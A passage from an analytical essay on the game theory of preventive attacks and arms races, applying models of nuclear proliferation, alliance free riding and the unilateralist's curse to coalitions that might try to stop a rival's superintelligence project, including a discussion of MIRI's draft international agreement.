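The coalition could instead pay the rival not to build. The rival would accept only if the payments were worth more to it than trying to build in secret, and the coalition would have to keep paying. But an attack would disarm the rival without any payment, so the more generous the deal, the more tempted the coalition is to attack. Debs and Monteiro find that such a deal may be impossible even between very patient states.

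### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq. According to the summary in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), Iraq could not commit to staying without nuclear weapons, and the United States could not definitively conclude that Iraq was not pursuing them. Removing either condition would have helped. If Iraq could have made that commitment, the United States would have had less to fear from gaps in its intelligence. With reliable intelligence, the United States could have deterred Iraq from building weapons and seen that the deterrence was working.

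On this reading, American leaders did not have to think Iraq probably had a bomb programme before attacking. A state that expects to lose little in a war needs little evidence. With sL = 50 and K = 5, a π just above 0.1 is enough. According to Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism*, the American national security strategy of September 2002 called for attacks on potential enemies whose capabilities and intentions were uncertain, and it placed the burden of proof on "rogue" states instead of waiting for evidence of their weapons.

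The model can explain how a rational government might attack a country that was not building anything, but it does not establish that the invasion of Iraq was a reasonable gamble, because it assumes that the attacker's probabilities are right on average. Friedman counts overestimating the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction among recent foreign policy failures. If officials put the probability at 0.9 when their evidence supported only 0.3, they could have followed the rule πsL > K and still attacked when they should not have.

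### A rival that refuses inspection

Saddam Hussein could have reduced the danger by cooperating fully with the inspectors. Jelnov and colleagues suggest why he did not. Many people in Iraq's ruling circle believed he had the weapons, and admitting he had none would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world. He also thought the admission might encourage Iran and Israel to attack him, and he did not expect American-led ground forces to reach the center of the country.

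Their model therefore adds an option for the rival, which can build in secret, refrain from building, or refrain and open its facilities to prove it. Rivals differ in how much opening would harm them. One type would open to prevent a likely attack, while the other would rather be attacked, and the coalition does not know which type it faces. If the facilities stay closed, the coalition receives an intelligence report of "bomb" or "no bomb", which is correct with probability α whether or not the rival has a bomb, and then decides whether to attack.

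If the rival badly wants the weapon, the coalition's behavior depends on whether the accuracy of its reports is above or below a critical level. Below that level, the coalition always attacks after a report of a bomb and sometimes attacks after a report that there is none. Above it, the coalition attacks only after a report of a bomb, and not always then.

In Jelnov and colleagues' numerical example, the rival's payoff if it is not attacked is 1 with a bomb and 0.15 without one. If it is attacked, its payoff is 0.1 if it has not built a bomb and 0 if it has. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rival is the type that always refuses inspection. When the intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, this type builds 82 per cent of the time, and the coalition attacks in 73 per cent of all cases. If this type has not built a bomb and the intelligence correctly reports that, the coalition still attacks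 37.5 per cent of the time. The coalition has good reason to suspect any rival that refuses inspection, and a report that is wrong one time in five does not remove the suspicion. The risk of an attack despite a clean report also makes building less attractive.

Raising the accuracy to 90 per cent in the same formulas takes the example past the critical level of about 86 per cent. The chance that the rival builds, counting both types, falls from 74 to 11 per cent, and the chance of an attack from 73 to 18 per cent. Mistaken attacks still happen in about 8 per cent of cases, so the share of attacks that hit nothing rises from 11 to 47 per cent. Almost all of the improvement comes from the rival choosing not to build. Since a bomb is now rare, a report of one is often a false alarm, as the warning sign was in the first example.

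More accurate spying can also make a rival less willing to open voluntarily to inspection, which would have settled whether it has a project. An innocent rival that would lose little by admitting inspectors lets them in when spying is 80 per cent accurate, because staying closed carries a one in two chance of attack. At 90 per cent accuracy the chance is about one in ten, so it keeps them out.

Mistaken attacks do become rare as the accuracy of the coalition's intelligence approaches 100 per cent, and with perfect intelligence the rival never builds and the coalition never attacks. Jelnov and colleagues also find that the rival does at least as well when the coalition's intelligence improves, and they suggest that it could gain by leaking accurate information about itself. However, they assume that the rival cannot affect the accuracy of that intelligence, whereas a real rival could move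 equipment underground or build a decoy. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, a later paper by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, considers a rival without a bomb that may want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. Such a rival would refuse to admit inspectors in the hope of being attacked.

### When to strike

A coalition that has seen one warning sign can wait for a second. In the earlier case where π is 0.47, attacking at once gains 3.5. Suppose a second sign is independent of the first and has the same rates of appearing when the project is real and when it is not. The coalition then has a 43 per cent chance of seeing the second sign, which would raise π to 0.88. Attacking only if the second sign appears gains 10.2 on average, nearly three times as much as attacking at once, and only 12 per cent of those attacks would be against a project that does not exist.

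That figure assumes the target is no harder to hit when the second sign appears. If the rival spreads its work over several sites in the meantime and s falls from 0.5 to 0.3, waiting is worth only 2.7 and the coalition should have attacked at once. The rival may also finish first, though in this example the coalition can accept up to a 59 per cent chance that a real project will finish while it waits. A coalition should therefore consider how fast its opportunity to attack is closing as well as how strong its evidence is.

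Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this timing problem. In their basic case, one state already has a new weapon and watches another try to acquire it. Everyone knows that the second state is trying, but nobody can be sure when it will succeed. Let λ be the chance that the rival succeeds in the next period if the coalition leaves it alone. When war costs each side d in every period, and the project would shift power by more than 2d, their condition for an attack becomes

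λ > (1 − δ)(1 + d − p1) / [δ(p1 − p2 − 2d)].

With δ = 0.9, d = 0.1, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.4, the coalition attacks once λ exceeds about 0.074. The coalition never attacks if the shift is no larger than 2d, even when the rival is certain to succeed tomorrow.

A project usually becomes more likely to succeed as work proceeds. Suppose λ is 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the second, and so on. The coalition puts off war for seven years and attacks in the eighth. By then there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival has finished. Waiting was still the right decision given what the coalition knew, so a project's success does not prove that its enemies were willing to accept it.

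Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. American leaders knew the programme existed but expected it to take much longer than it did. Other accounts put more weight on America's lack of readiness for war or on moral objections to starting one.

The argument also implies that the rival has a reason to hide its progress even after the coalition has discovered the project. If the coalition could follow every step, it would wait until success was imminent and then attack. Without any view of the rival's progress, it has to spread its estimate of when the project will succeed over many possible dates, and λ may never be high enough in any one year to prompt an attack.

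In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a coalition that learns about this progress imperfectly. The programme starts at a rudimentary stage and may reach an advanced one, from which it can succeed. The coalition occasionally discovers which stage the programme has reached, and it attacks at once if the programme is advanced. The rest of the time it gets no new information, and its estimate of the programme's progress rises only because the rival has had longer to work.

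Suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of reaching the advanced stage and, once there, a 20 per cent chance each year of succeeding. Bas and Coe's formula gives a probability of 0.08 that an unfinished programme has reached the advanced stage after one year without success, 0.26 after five years and 0.36 after ten. The probability never rises above 0.44, because a programme that had been at the advanced stage for long would probably have succeeded by now, and everyone would know.

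If the coalition's threshold for attacking is 0.4, it attacks after sixteen years of silence, and about six in ten such attacks find a rudimentary programme. But a rival whose progress the coalition never detected would have a 69 per cent chance of finishing before the attack. The same rule can therefore lead to a mistaken attack or a surprise bomb, depending on luck. If the threshold is 0.5, the coalition never attacks because of silence alone.

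Slowing the rival down can backfire by making the coalition less willing to attack. In the example with a threshold of 0.074, a rival with a 10 per cent chance of success each year can expect an attack. If sabotage halves that chance to 5 per cent, the coalition prefers to wait, and if nothing else changes, the rival has a 40 per cent chance of success over ten years. Bas and Coe warn that delaying a programme or monitoring it more closely may encourage proliferation. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they conclude that governments should judge each measure by its likely effect on each potential builder.

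The prospect of an attack also affects when the two sides can make a deal. In further work, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. In a late deal, the other side threatens immediate conflict, not just sanctions, but still has to offer the builder more generous terms. A builder that expects a good offer later will therefore refuse a modest one now and keep working.

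The coalition may not have the new technology itself. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, war can still happen in this situation if one side is much more likely to get the technology first or to gain more from it. Fear of a later war adds to the pressure to attack, since a peace that will probably end in war anyway is worth less. Bas and Coe suggest that worry about Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967, when neither side had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though they call the historical work behind this view controversial. Burdette and Demelash compared the same two situations for advanced AI and judged war more likely when a state is defending a monopoly.

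### Whether transparency prevents war

Debs and Monteiro's model supports the common belief that transparency reduces war. A rival has no reason to start a project that it expects the coalition to discover and destroy, and the coalition has no reason to attack if it can see that no project is under way.

If the rivals have already made their choices, however, transparency can either prevent wars or cause them. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 suspects have real projects. When s = 0.5 and the coalition has only the warning sign to go on, it attacks 17 suspects, 9 of them innocent. With full transparency, it would attack only the 10 with real projects, so there would be seven fewer wars. When s = 0.3, the warning sign is too weak to justify any attack. Full transparency raises π to 1 for the 10 real projects, above the threshold of 0.67, so the coalition attacks them all. Transparency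 then causes ten wars by revealing projects that the coalition had missed or been too unsure of to attack.

It therefore matters a great deal when the rival learns that the coalition will be able to see its project. If the rival knows before starting, it may never start. If a defector exposes the project two years in, the exposure comes too late to influence the decision to start and may set off an attack.

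Even advance warning will not deter a rival that would rather build and be attacked than not build. In the earlier example, the rival would lose only 30 in an attack with an even chance of success. Neither side was in any doubt, yet the rival built and the coalition attacked.

Rivals also won't volunteer the information that matters most. Bas and Coe argue that a state making slow progress may invite inspectors to prove it, while a state making fast progress will delay disclosure or avoid it. Assurances alone are not credible, since both states would say that their progress was slow. Refusing inspection does not prove that a rival has something to hide, since Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate fully when he had no weapons to hide. Inspection may also fail to protect an innocent rival if the coalition has other reasons to attack, such as wanting the rival's resources.

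Some models find that uncertainty makes war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Shifts in power can still cause wars, but less often than standard models predict. Governments seem likely to be less certain about how an unfamiliar technology would shift power than about a nuclear programme, whose military consequences they understand well.

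Jelnov and colleagues also discuss a 2008 model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which ambiguity makes the weaker state less likely to build, the reverse of their own result. Jelnov and colleagues assume that the stronger state wants to attack if there is a weapon to destroy. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a strong state whose decision depends on the weapon wants to attack only if there is none, because a finished weapon would deter it. A weak state can then protect itself by leaving it unclear whether it has a weapon, without the expense of building one. If the same holds for a transformative project, a rival may be safer when the coalition suspects that the project is already finished than when it believes the project is a year from completion.

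## How a coalition of many members decides

The calculations so far have treated the coalition as a single government with one loss L and one cost K. Suppose instead that it has ten equal members, each of which would lose 10 if the rival finished. An attack still has an even chance of success and costs 20, but the member that carries it out bears the whole cost. The attack passes the test sL > K for the coalition as a whole, because it would save the ten members 50 on average at a cost of 20. But a member acting alone would bear a cost of 20 to save itself 5 on average, so no member attacks, even though the coalition has the means and a good reason to.

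### Free riding

The members hold back because stopping the project protects all of them, including those that did nothing to help. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains NATO's shortage of troops in much the same way. Each ally buys defence until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, and ignores what the unit is worth to the others. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the larger members pay a greater share of the cost than they receive of the benefits. In the simplest version of the model, the large ally wants more defence than the small one would ever buy, so once the large ally has bought it, the small one buys none.

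Olson and Zeckhauser checked the theory against 1964 figures for fourteen NATO countries. Larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, more than anyone except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser give as an example of a purely national reason to keep an army. Private benefits of this kind reduce free riding.

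Alliance budgets are only a rough guide to a decision about a single attack. An alliance whose members all spend too little still has an army, but a partial attack is useless, so free riding can leave the coalition with nothing.

The ten members could solve the problem by contributing 2 each, which would leave each of them 3 ahead. But a member that refused to contribute would come out 5 ahead, provided the others still attacked. Even if five members refused, the other five would still gain by contributing 4 each, so every member can hope to be one of the five that contribute nothing. The largest member cannot easily force the others to contribute because, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out, it would suffer most if it carried out a threat to withhold its own contribution.

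"An Economic Theory of Alliances" predicts that free riding will fade in an all-out war or a time of exceptional insecurity. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more help. A coalition that feared for its survival might behave the same way, although Britain was already at war and the rival here has not attacked anyone.

### One member with more at stake

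Now suppose that one member bears 60 of the total loss of 100. It would save 30 by spending 20, so it attacks alone, and the others save 20 between them without spending anything. With these numbers, any member that bears more than 40 per cent of the loss is willing to attack alone. A member might have that much at stake because it is large, borders the rival or is an old enemy of the rival.

Two such members may be less likely to act than one. If two members bear 50 each, either would save 25 by attacking, and would attack if it were sure that the other would not. But each would rather the other did it. If neither knows what the other will do, and a second attack would add nothing to the first, then in equilibrium each attacks with probability 0.2, and there is a 64 per cent chance that neither does.

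Retaliation can make an attack harmful to the coalition without discouraging the member that carries it out. Suppose one member again bears 60 of the loss, and the rival's retaliation would make the other members lose a further 40. The coalition now loses 60 in total from the attack and saves 50. The member with the most at stake still attacks, because it compares only its own saving of 30 with its own loss of 20. It ends up 10 better off, while its allies end up 20 worse off.

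The coalition's combined gains and losses are therefore a poor predictor of whether it will attack. Ten equal members pass up an attack that would help them, while a member of an unequal coalition launches one that leaves the coalition as a whole worse off. Predicting an attack requires knowing which members can strike alone and how much each of those members stands to lose.

### When the most alarmed member decides

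Members will also disagree about how dangerous the project is, which matters when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in the model wants what is best for the whole group, but each member estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The action is therefore taken whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

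Suppose the true value of an attack is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly favour the attack 16 per cent of the time. If each member can act alone, the chance that at least one attacks is about 50 per cent with four members and 82 per cent with ten. If everyone must consent, the most pessimistic member can block an attack that would help. The table applies the model to five members and compares an attack worth −1 with one worth +1.

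| Rule for deciding | Harmful attack goes ahead | Worthwhile attack goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may act | 58% | over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Every member must agree | under 1% | 42% |

Majority voting looks excellent here only because the model assumes that members' errors are independent. But allies share intelligence, and if all five relied on the same dishonest defector, they could vote unanimously for a mistaken attack.

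The members would also have to decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to act, but note the case for including everyone the action would affect. In the retaliation example, the member with 60 at stake may be the only one with suitable weapons. In that case, it would win one to nothing if only members able to attack could vote, but would probably lose nine to one if the whole coalition voted.

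Even without a vote, the most alarmed member could take into account that it is more alarmed than its allies. If they have studied the same project and decided against attacking, its own estimate of the danger is probably too high. In one version of the model, each member of a two-member coalition should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and each member of a four-member coalition only if its estimate is 1. A government that believes its survival is at stake may not adjust for its allies' judgment in this way. It may also suspect that they are holding back because they would rather not bear the burden of attacking, in which case their inaction is weak evidence about the danger.

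An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes a more favourable view of acting alone than Bostrom and colleagues do, but they too accept that it has sometimes done good. They also accept that the curse may help where something else makes people too reluctant to act. Free riding is one source of such reluctance. One of ten equal members would attack alone only if it estimated the coalition's total loss at more than 400, four times the true figure. A member that bears 60 per cent of the loss would attack if its estimate were above 67. The curse is therefore much more dangerous when one or two well-armed members would bear most of the loss.

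### Payments, vetoes and fear of an ally's victory

Payments between members can prevent a harmful attack as well as fund a useful one. In the retaliation example, the attacker gains 10 and its allies lose 20, so the allies could pay the attacker 15 to hold back and everyone would be better off. But the attacker could take the money and attack next year. It would also have an incentive to exaggerate its alarm to get a larger payment. Yearly payments that end if it attacks would be safer for the allies than a single large one.

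The rival can also pay to prevent an attack. With the same total loss, cost and chance of success, a united coalition would want at least 30 up front to let the project continue. If only the member with 60 at stake is willing to attack, the rival can buy that member off with 10. If the coalition has ten equal members, the rival need not pay anything, because none of them would attack alone.

The rival could offer coalition members trade or access to the finished system. Suppose the system would leave a member worse off by 10 without access, but only by 2 with it. That member would have little interest in an attack and might even warn the rival. An embargo is especially vulnerable to such offers. If ten countries supply something the project needs, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only 60 per cent. Any important supplier can in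 effect veto the embargo, whereas an attack may need only one willing member. A divided coalition could therefore use force because it could not organise a milder response.

Allies may also fear one another. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives the Holy League of 1571–1573 as an example. Venice often traded with the Ottoman Empire and feared Spanish power, but it joined Spain to fight the Ottomans. *The Coalition* argues that a serious enough threat can unite even bitter rivals, as Japan united the Chinese Nationalists and Communists. But all its examples are coalitions that did form, and several formed after the enemy had already invaded. It may be harder to unite against a project that has not yet hurt anybody.

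MIRI also observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that members start planning for the aftermath before the fighting ends. This could be a serious obstacle if the coalition's leading member has its own transformative project. Suppose an ally would lose 10 if the rival finished first and 8 if the leader did, and that stopping the rival would let the leader finish. A successful attack then saves the ally only 2, instead of the 10 it would save if the leader had no project. With s = 0.5, its expected saving falls from 5 to 1. An ally that feared the leader more than the rival would want the rival's project to survive as a counterweight.

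The leader has an extra reason to attack, because doing so would remove a competitor. This benefit is private, like Portugal's from its war in Angola, and it could lead the leader to pay for an attack that its allies no longer want. The leader might promise to share its finished system, but the allies would have the same reason to doubt that promise as the coalition has to doubt the rival's. A ban that also bound the leader would reassure the allies more, if they could verify it.

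Matters could be worse if several members already had AI systems capable of improving themselves. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that actors with such systems might jointly prevent others from building them, provided that these actors are few and have similar values. Otherwise, it predicts that the least scrupulous actor will strike first, because more scrupulous actors will hesitate to risk mass destruction. One commenter replies that if a first strike could win, well-meaning actors could use the same capability to stop further projects. The author agrees that they could, but doubts that they would do it in time.

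### A draft agreement and its enforcement

The most detailed published plan for a coalition of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation, restrict research that could get around the limit, and bring all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, the coalition would have to stop outsiders as well as members from building one.

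No member would be obliged to stop a rival's project itself. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against states outside the agreement. The draft agreement encourages but does not require them to help detect foreign projects. According to its commentary, they would have strong reasons to watch for such projects anyway. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory suggests that most would leave the work to the United States and China, which would also pay the coalition's regular budget.

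In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI suggests that the founders cover much of the early cost of monitoring and that rich members help poorer ones. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips. These benefits give states a reason to join because the coalition can withhold them from outsiders, which it cannot do with protection from superintelligence. But they give members little reason to volunteer for an attack.

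The draft agreement lets any single member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. These actions range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, and the target can be an outsider or another member. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must act proportionately, limit harm to civilians where practical, explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

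Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. This makes attacking less risky for the attacker, so both necessary and mistaken attacks become more likely. An outsider has made no such promise and could still retaliate. In the earlier example, the allies that lost 20 would have given up the right to punish the member responsible, unless the Council found that the action had been unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The Council could then call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

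The Council must also agree unanimously, the most restrictive rule in the earlier table, before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Force falls under the most permissive rule, so one member can launch an attack even if another has blocked an inspection that might have shown it to be unnecessary. To slow members down, the drafters give a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, a timetable meant to be fast enough that others will wait for a ruling. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

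A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Members would presumably find it much harder to enforce these terms against the United States or China than against a small state.

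### What members would have to believe

In the ten-member example, the members divided the loss among themselves. That makes sense if they fear domination by the rival, which would hurt some of them more than others. But MIRI fears that nobody could control the superintelligence and that it would kill everyone, in which case every member would lose everything. Even a small state could then have enough at stake to attack alone. Free riding would be a weaker restraint, though each member would still prefer that another took the risk. More states could also start a war by misjudgement.

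Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. Whether it would justify an attack depends on the target. Suppose a member values everything it has at 100 and thinks a project has a 10 per cent chance of destroying all of it. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project would save an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. That is worthwhile against a weak state if the expected loss from attacking is 1. If the target has nuclear weapons, and attacking it carries a one in ten chance of a war that would destroy nearly everything the member has, the expected loss is about 10. The attack would then be worthwhile only if the member put the chance of extinction above 20 per cent.

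The member would also have to believe that stopping this project would prevent the disaster, rather than leave the next developer to cause it. If stopping the project has only a 0.1 chance of preventing the disaster, attacking the nuclear-armed state would avert too little expected loss to be worthwhile, even if the member is certain that superintelligence would be fatal. Leaders who give more weight to future generations might accept worse odds, since they would count extinction as a greater loss than everything their country now has.

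In the world that MIRI's *The Coalition* treats as plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other governments and companies range from supportive to hostile. Some hostile ones are so attracted by the prospect of unlimited wealth and power that threats will not deter them, so the coalition has to be ready to stop them by force.

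Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, allows that leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force, but thinks that those worried enough to restrain their own countries would probably enforce the rule on others. But a government could consistently give up its own project and still refuse to attack a nuclear power, because giving up the project might reduce its economic growth somewhat, while an attack could lead to the destruction of its cities.

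Members would also need confidence in one another. MIRI warns that if members learn of a forbidden project and are not certain they can stop it, those with enough computing hardware may quit the agreement and race to build a superintelligence themselves. Each would be more likely to quit if it expected the others to. The coalition might therefore have to attack quickly to stay together, even if the attack had a poor chance of success. If it failed, members would have even more reason to race.

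## Game models of the race to build advanced AI

Game theorists have built several models of the contest a government would enter if it left the coalition in order to race. In most of them, states can only choose whether to race or hold back, and no one can attack.

Root's model is an exception. Its basic version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by competing whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes competition more tempting and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only in an extended version that includes dangers both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

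### A game that includes an attack

An example with invented payoffs shows how an attack can be the equilibrium. The coalition and the rival each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If the side that finishes first keeps control of its system, it gets 100 and the other side gets −100. The winner has a 10% chance of losing control, in which case each side gets −500. If both build, the coalition has a 70% chance of finishing first.

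The coalition can also attack the rival's project while building its own. An attack lowers the coalition's payoff by 20 and the rival's by 10, and has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If it fails, the race continues as before. If the rival has no project, an attack still lowers the coalition's payoff by 20 but doesn't lower the rival's. Each cell lists the coalition's payoff first.

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
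|---|---|---|
| Coalition holds back | 0, 0 | −140, 40 |
| Coalition builds | 40, −140 | −14, −86 |
| Coalition builds and attacks | 20, −140 | −7, −123 |

If both sides build and neither attacks, the coalition's expected payoff is 0.9 × (70 − 30) = 36 from the race minus 0.1 × 500 = 50 for the risk of disaster, or −14. Attacking raises its chance of finishing first from 0.7 to 0.85, which raises the expected payoff from the race to 63. Subtracting the same 50 for the risk of disaster and 20 for the attack leaves −7.

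The rival does better by building, whatever the coalition does. Since the rival builds, the coalition does best by attacking, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, though both sides would prefer the top left. The prospect of an attack does not deter the rival, because if the rival stopped building, the coalition would build alone and the rival would get −140. MAIM could have the same problem if the state threatening sabotage were racing too.

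### The cost of attacking and the value of winning

The earlier test, sL > K, still applies. The coalition's loss L is now the chance that the rival wins with a controllable system multiplied by the gap between winning and losing, or 0.3 × 0.9 × 200 = 54. With s = 0.5, an attack reduces this loss by 27. If the attack's cost K rises above 27, the coalition no longer attacks in equilibrium, but both sides keep racing.

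Lowering the value of winning can prevent the race as well as the attack. Suppose losing is always as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth less than about 74, the coalition races without attacking. Below about 56, mutual restraint becomes a second equilibrium, because the risk of disaster then outweighs the value of winning even for a side that builds unopposed. If winning is worth 200, the coalition would attack even if doing so reduced its payoff by up to 54.

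Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study this trade-off without an attack. Two identical countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to get the technology first. Acceleration improves a country's chances but takes resources away from safety, and if either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. Let A be the payoff from finishing first, B the payoff from finishing second, and x the chance that a country at normal speed beats one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

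(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. If the shared cost is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is more than 16, going slowly together is also an equilibrium. Accelerating together is still an equilibrium however large the cost, because once one country accelerates, the other bears the full cost whether or not it accelerates too.

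The value of winning is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a recent argument by Fearon that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of the race would keep its deterrent and the winner would gain less. But governments act on their own estimates, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

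### The chance of losing control

Suppose the chance of losing control in the worked example rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Building alone is now worth 75 − 125 = −50, so neither side wants to build if the other stops, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But it is still also an equilibrium for the rival to build and the coalition to attack. If the rival builds, the coalition gets −92.5 by attacking and −95 by only racing. The rival gets −187.5 by building under attack and −200 by letting the coalition win alone.

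Restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of losing control reaches about 0.17, but the other equilibrium still includes attack until that chance reaches 0.33. Between those figures, two governments that agree on every number could end up at peace or at war, depending on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this kind of situation, with one good and one bad equilibrium, a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

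*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online post from August 2026, argues that the real race probably has this structure. In its model, restraint is an equilibrium if the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more. One commenter objects that leaders who expected AI to save them from ageing and death might value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

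The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing cannot by itself make restraint unstable. But that harm does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. With D nine times W and a 20 per cent chance of doom, a state should hold back if it puts the probability that the other will do so above 0.44. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, this threshold rises to 0.62.

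*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, also describes the race as a trust dilemma and concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. As the paper describes the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The printed table reverses the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine. This threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth 10, a value chosen for illustration. If it were worth only 3, the threshold would be one half.

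### A disaster that strikes everyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proves that the prospect of a disaster, however large, need not stop a race by itself. In the model, two states decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. The system becomes safer the longer they wait, but if one waits too long, the other deploys first. A disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so its harm cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

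Suppose a state loses 10 by deploying a system that has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control, each state loses 400 in a disaster, and the state that goes second gets no prize. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. But going first is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds (10 + 80)/0.8 = 112.5. Between those values, each state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 212.5. In Tan's account, a nuclear first strike differs because a state that does not strike survives, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive.

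Misplaced confidence in its own system gives a state more reason to go first. If it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 70 per cent, it expects a further gain of 0.1 × 400 = 40 from going first, which covers the cost of deployment even if the prize is worthless.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. In the worked example both sides can stop, so a bad enough disaster makes restraint possible. But while the coalition is building its own system, the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether it also attacks. Attacking then changes who wins but doesn't remove the danger, so the loss L of 54 does not include the 500 for the disaster.

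An attack by a coalition that has given up building can remove the danger. Suppose the chance of losing control is 0.4, and add the option of attacking without building. If the rival builds, the coalition's payoffs are:

- −260 if it holds back,
- −176 if it builds,
- −178 if it builds and attacks,
- −150 if it attacks without building.

If the rival stops, the coalition loses 20 by attacking without building, which is still much better than building. So the coalition won't build, whether or not the rival does. The rival agrees about the danger. It would get −140 by building undisturbed and −80 by building under attack, so it stops, and the coalition has nothing to attack. Without the extra option, racing would still be an equilibrium.

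The outcome changes if the two sides disagree about the chance of losing control. If the rival puts it at only 0.05, it expects a payoff of 70 from building undisturbed and 25 from building under attack, so it builds either way. The coalition still puts the chance at 0.4, so it attacks. Convincing only the coalition of the danger would therefore make war more likely, while convincing both sides could prevent it.

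### Unequal sides

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries, which doesn't fit a coalition that holds most of the world's resources. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Roussel and colleagues, comes closer because it has a frontrunner and a laggard, who each choose to race or pause. Racing increases a side's chance of finishing first, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a winner that paused has no such risk. One side still wins if both pause, so a pause in this model is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban.

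Suppose the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part. If the sides are equal, their formulas give these results, with the cost of losing control measured in multiples of the value of a safe win:

- Below 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both may race or both may pause.
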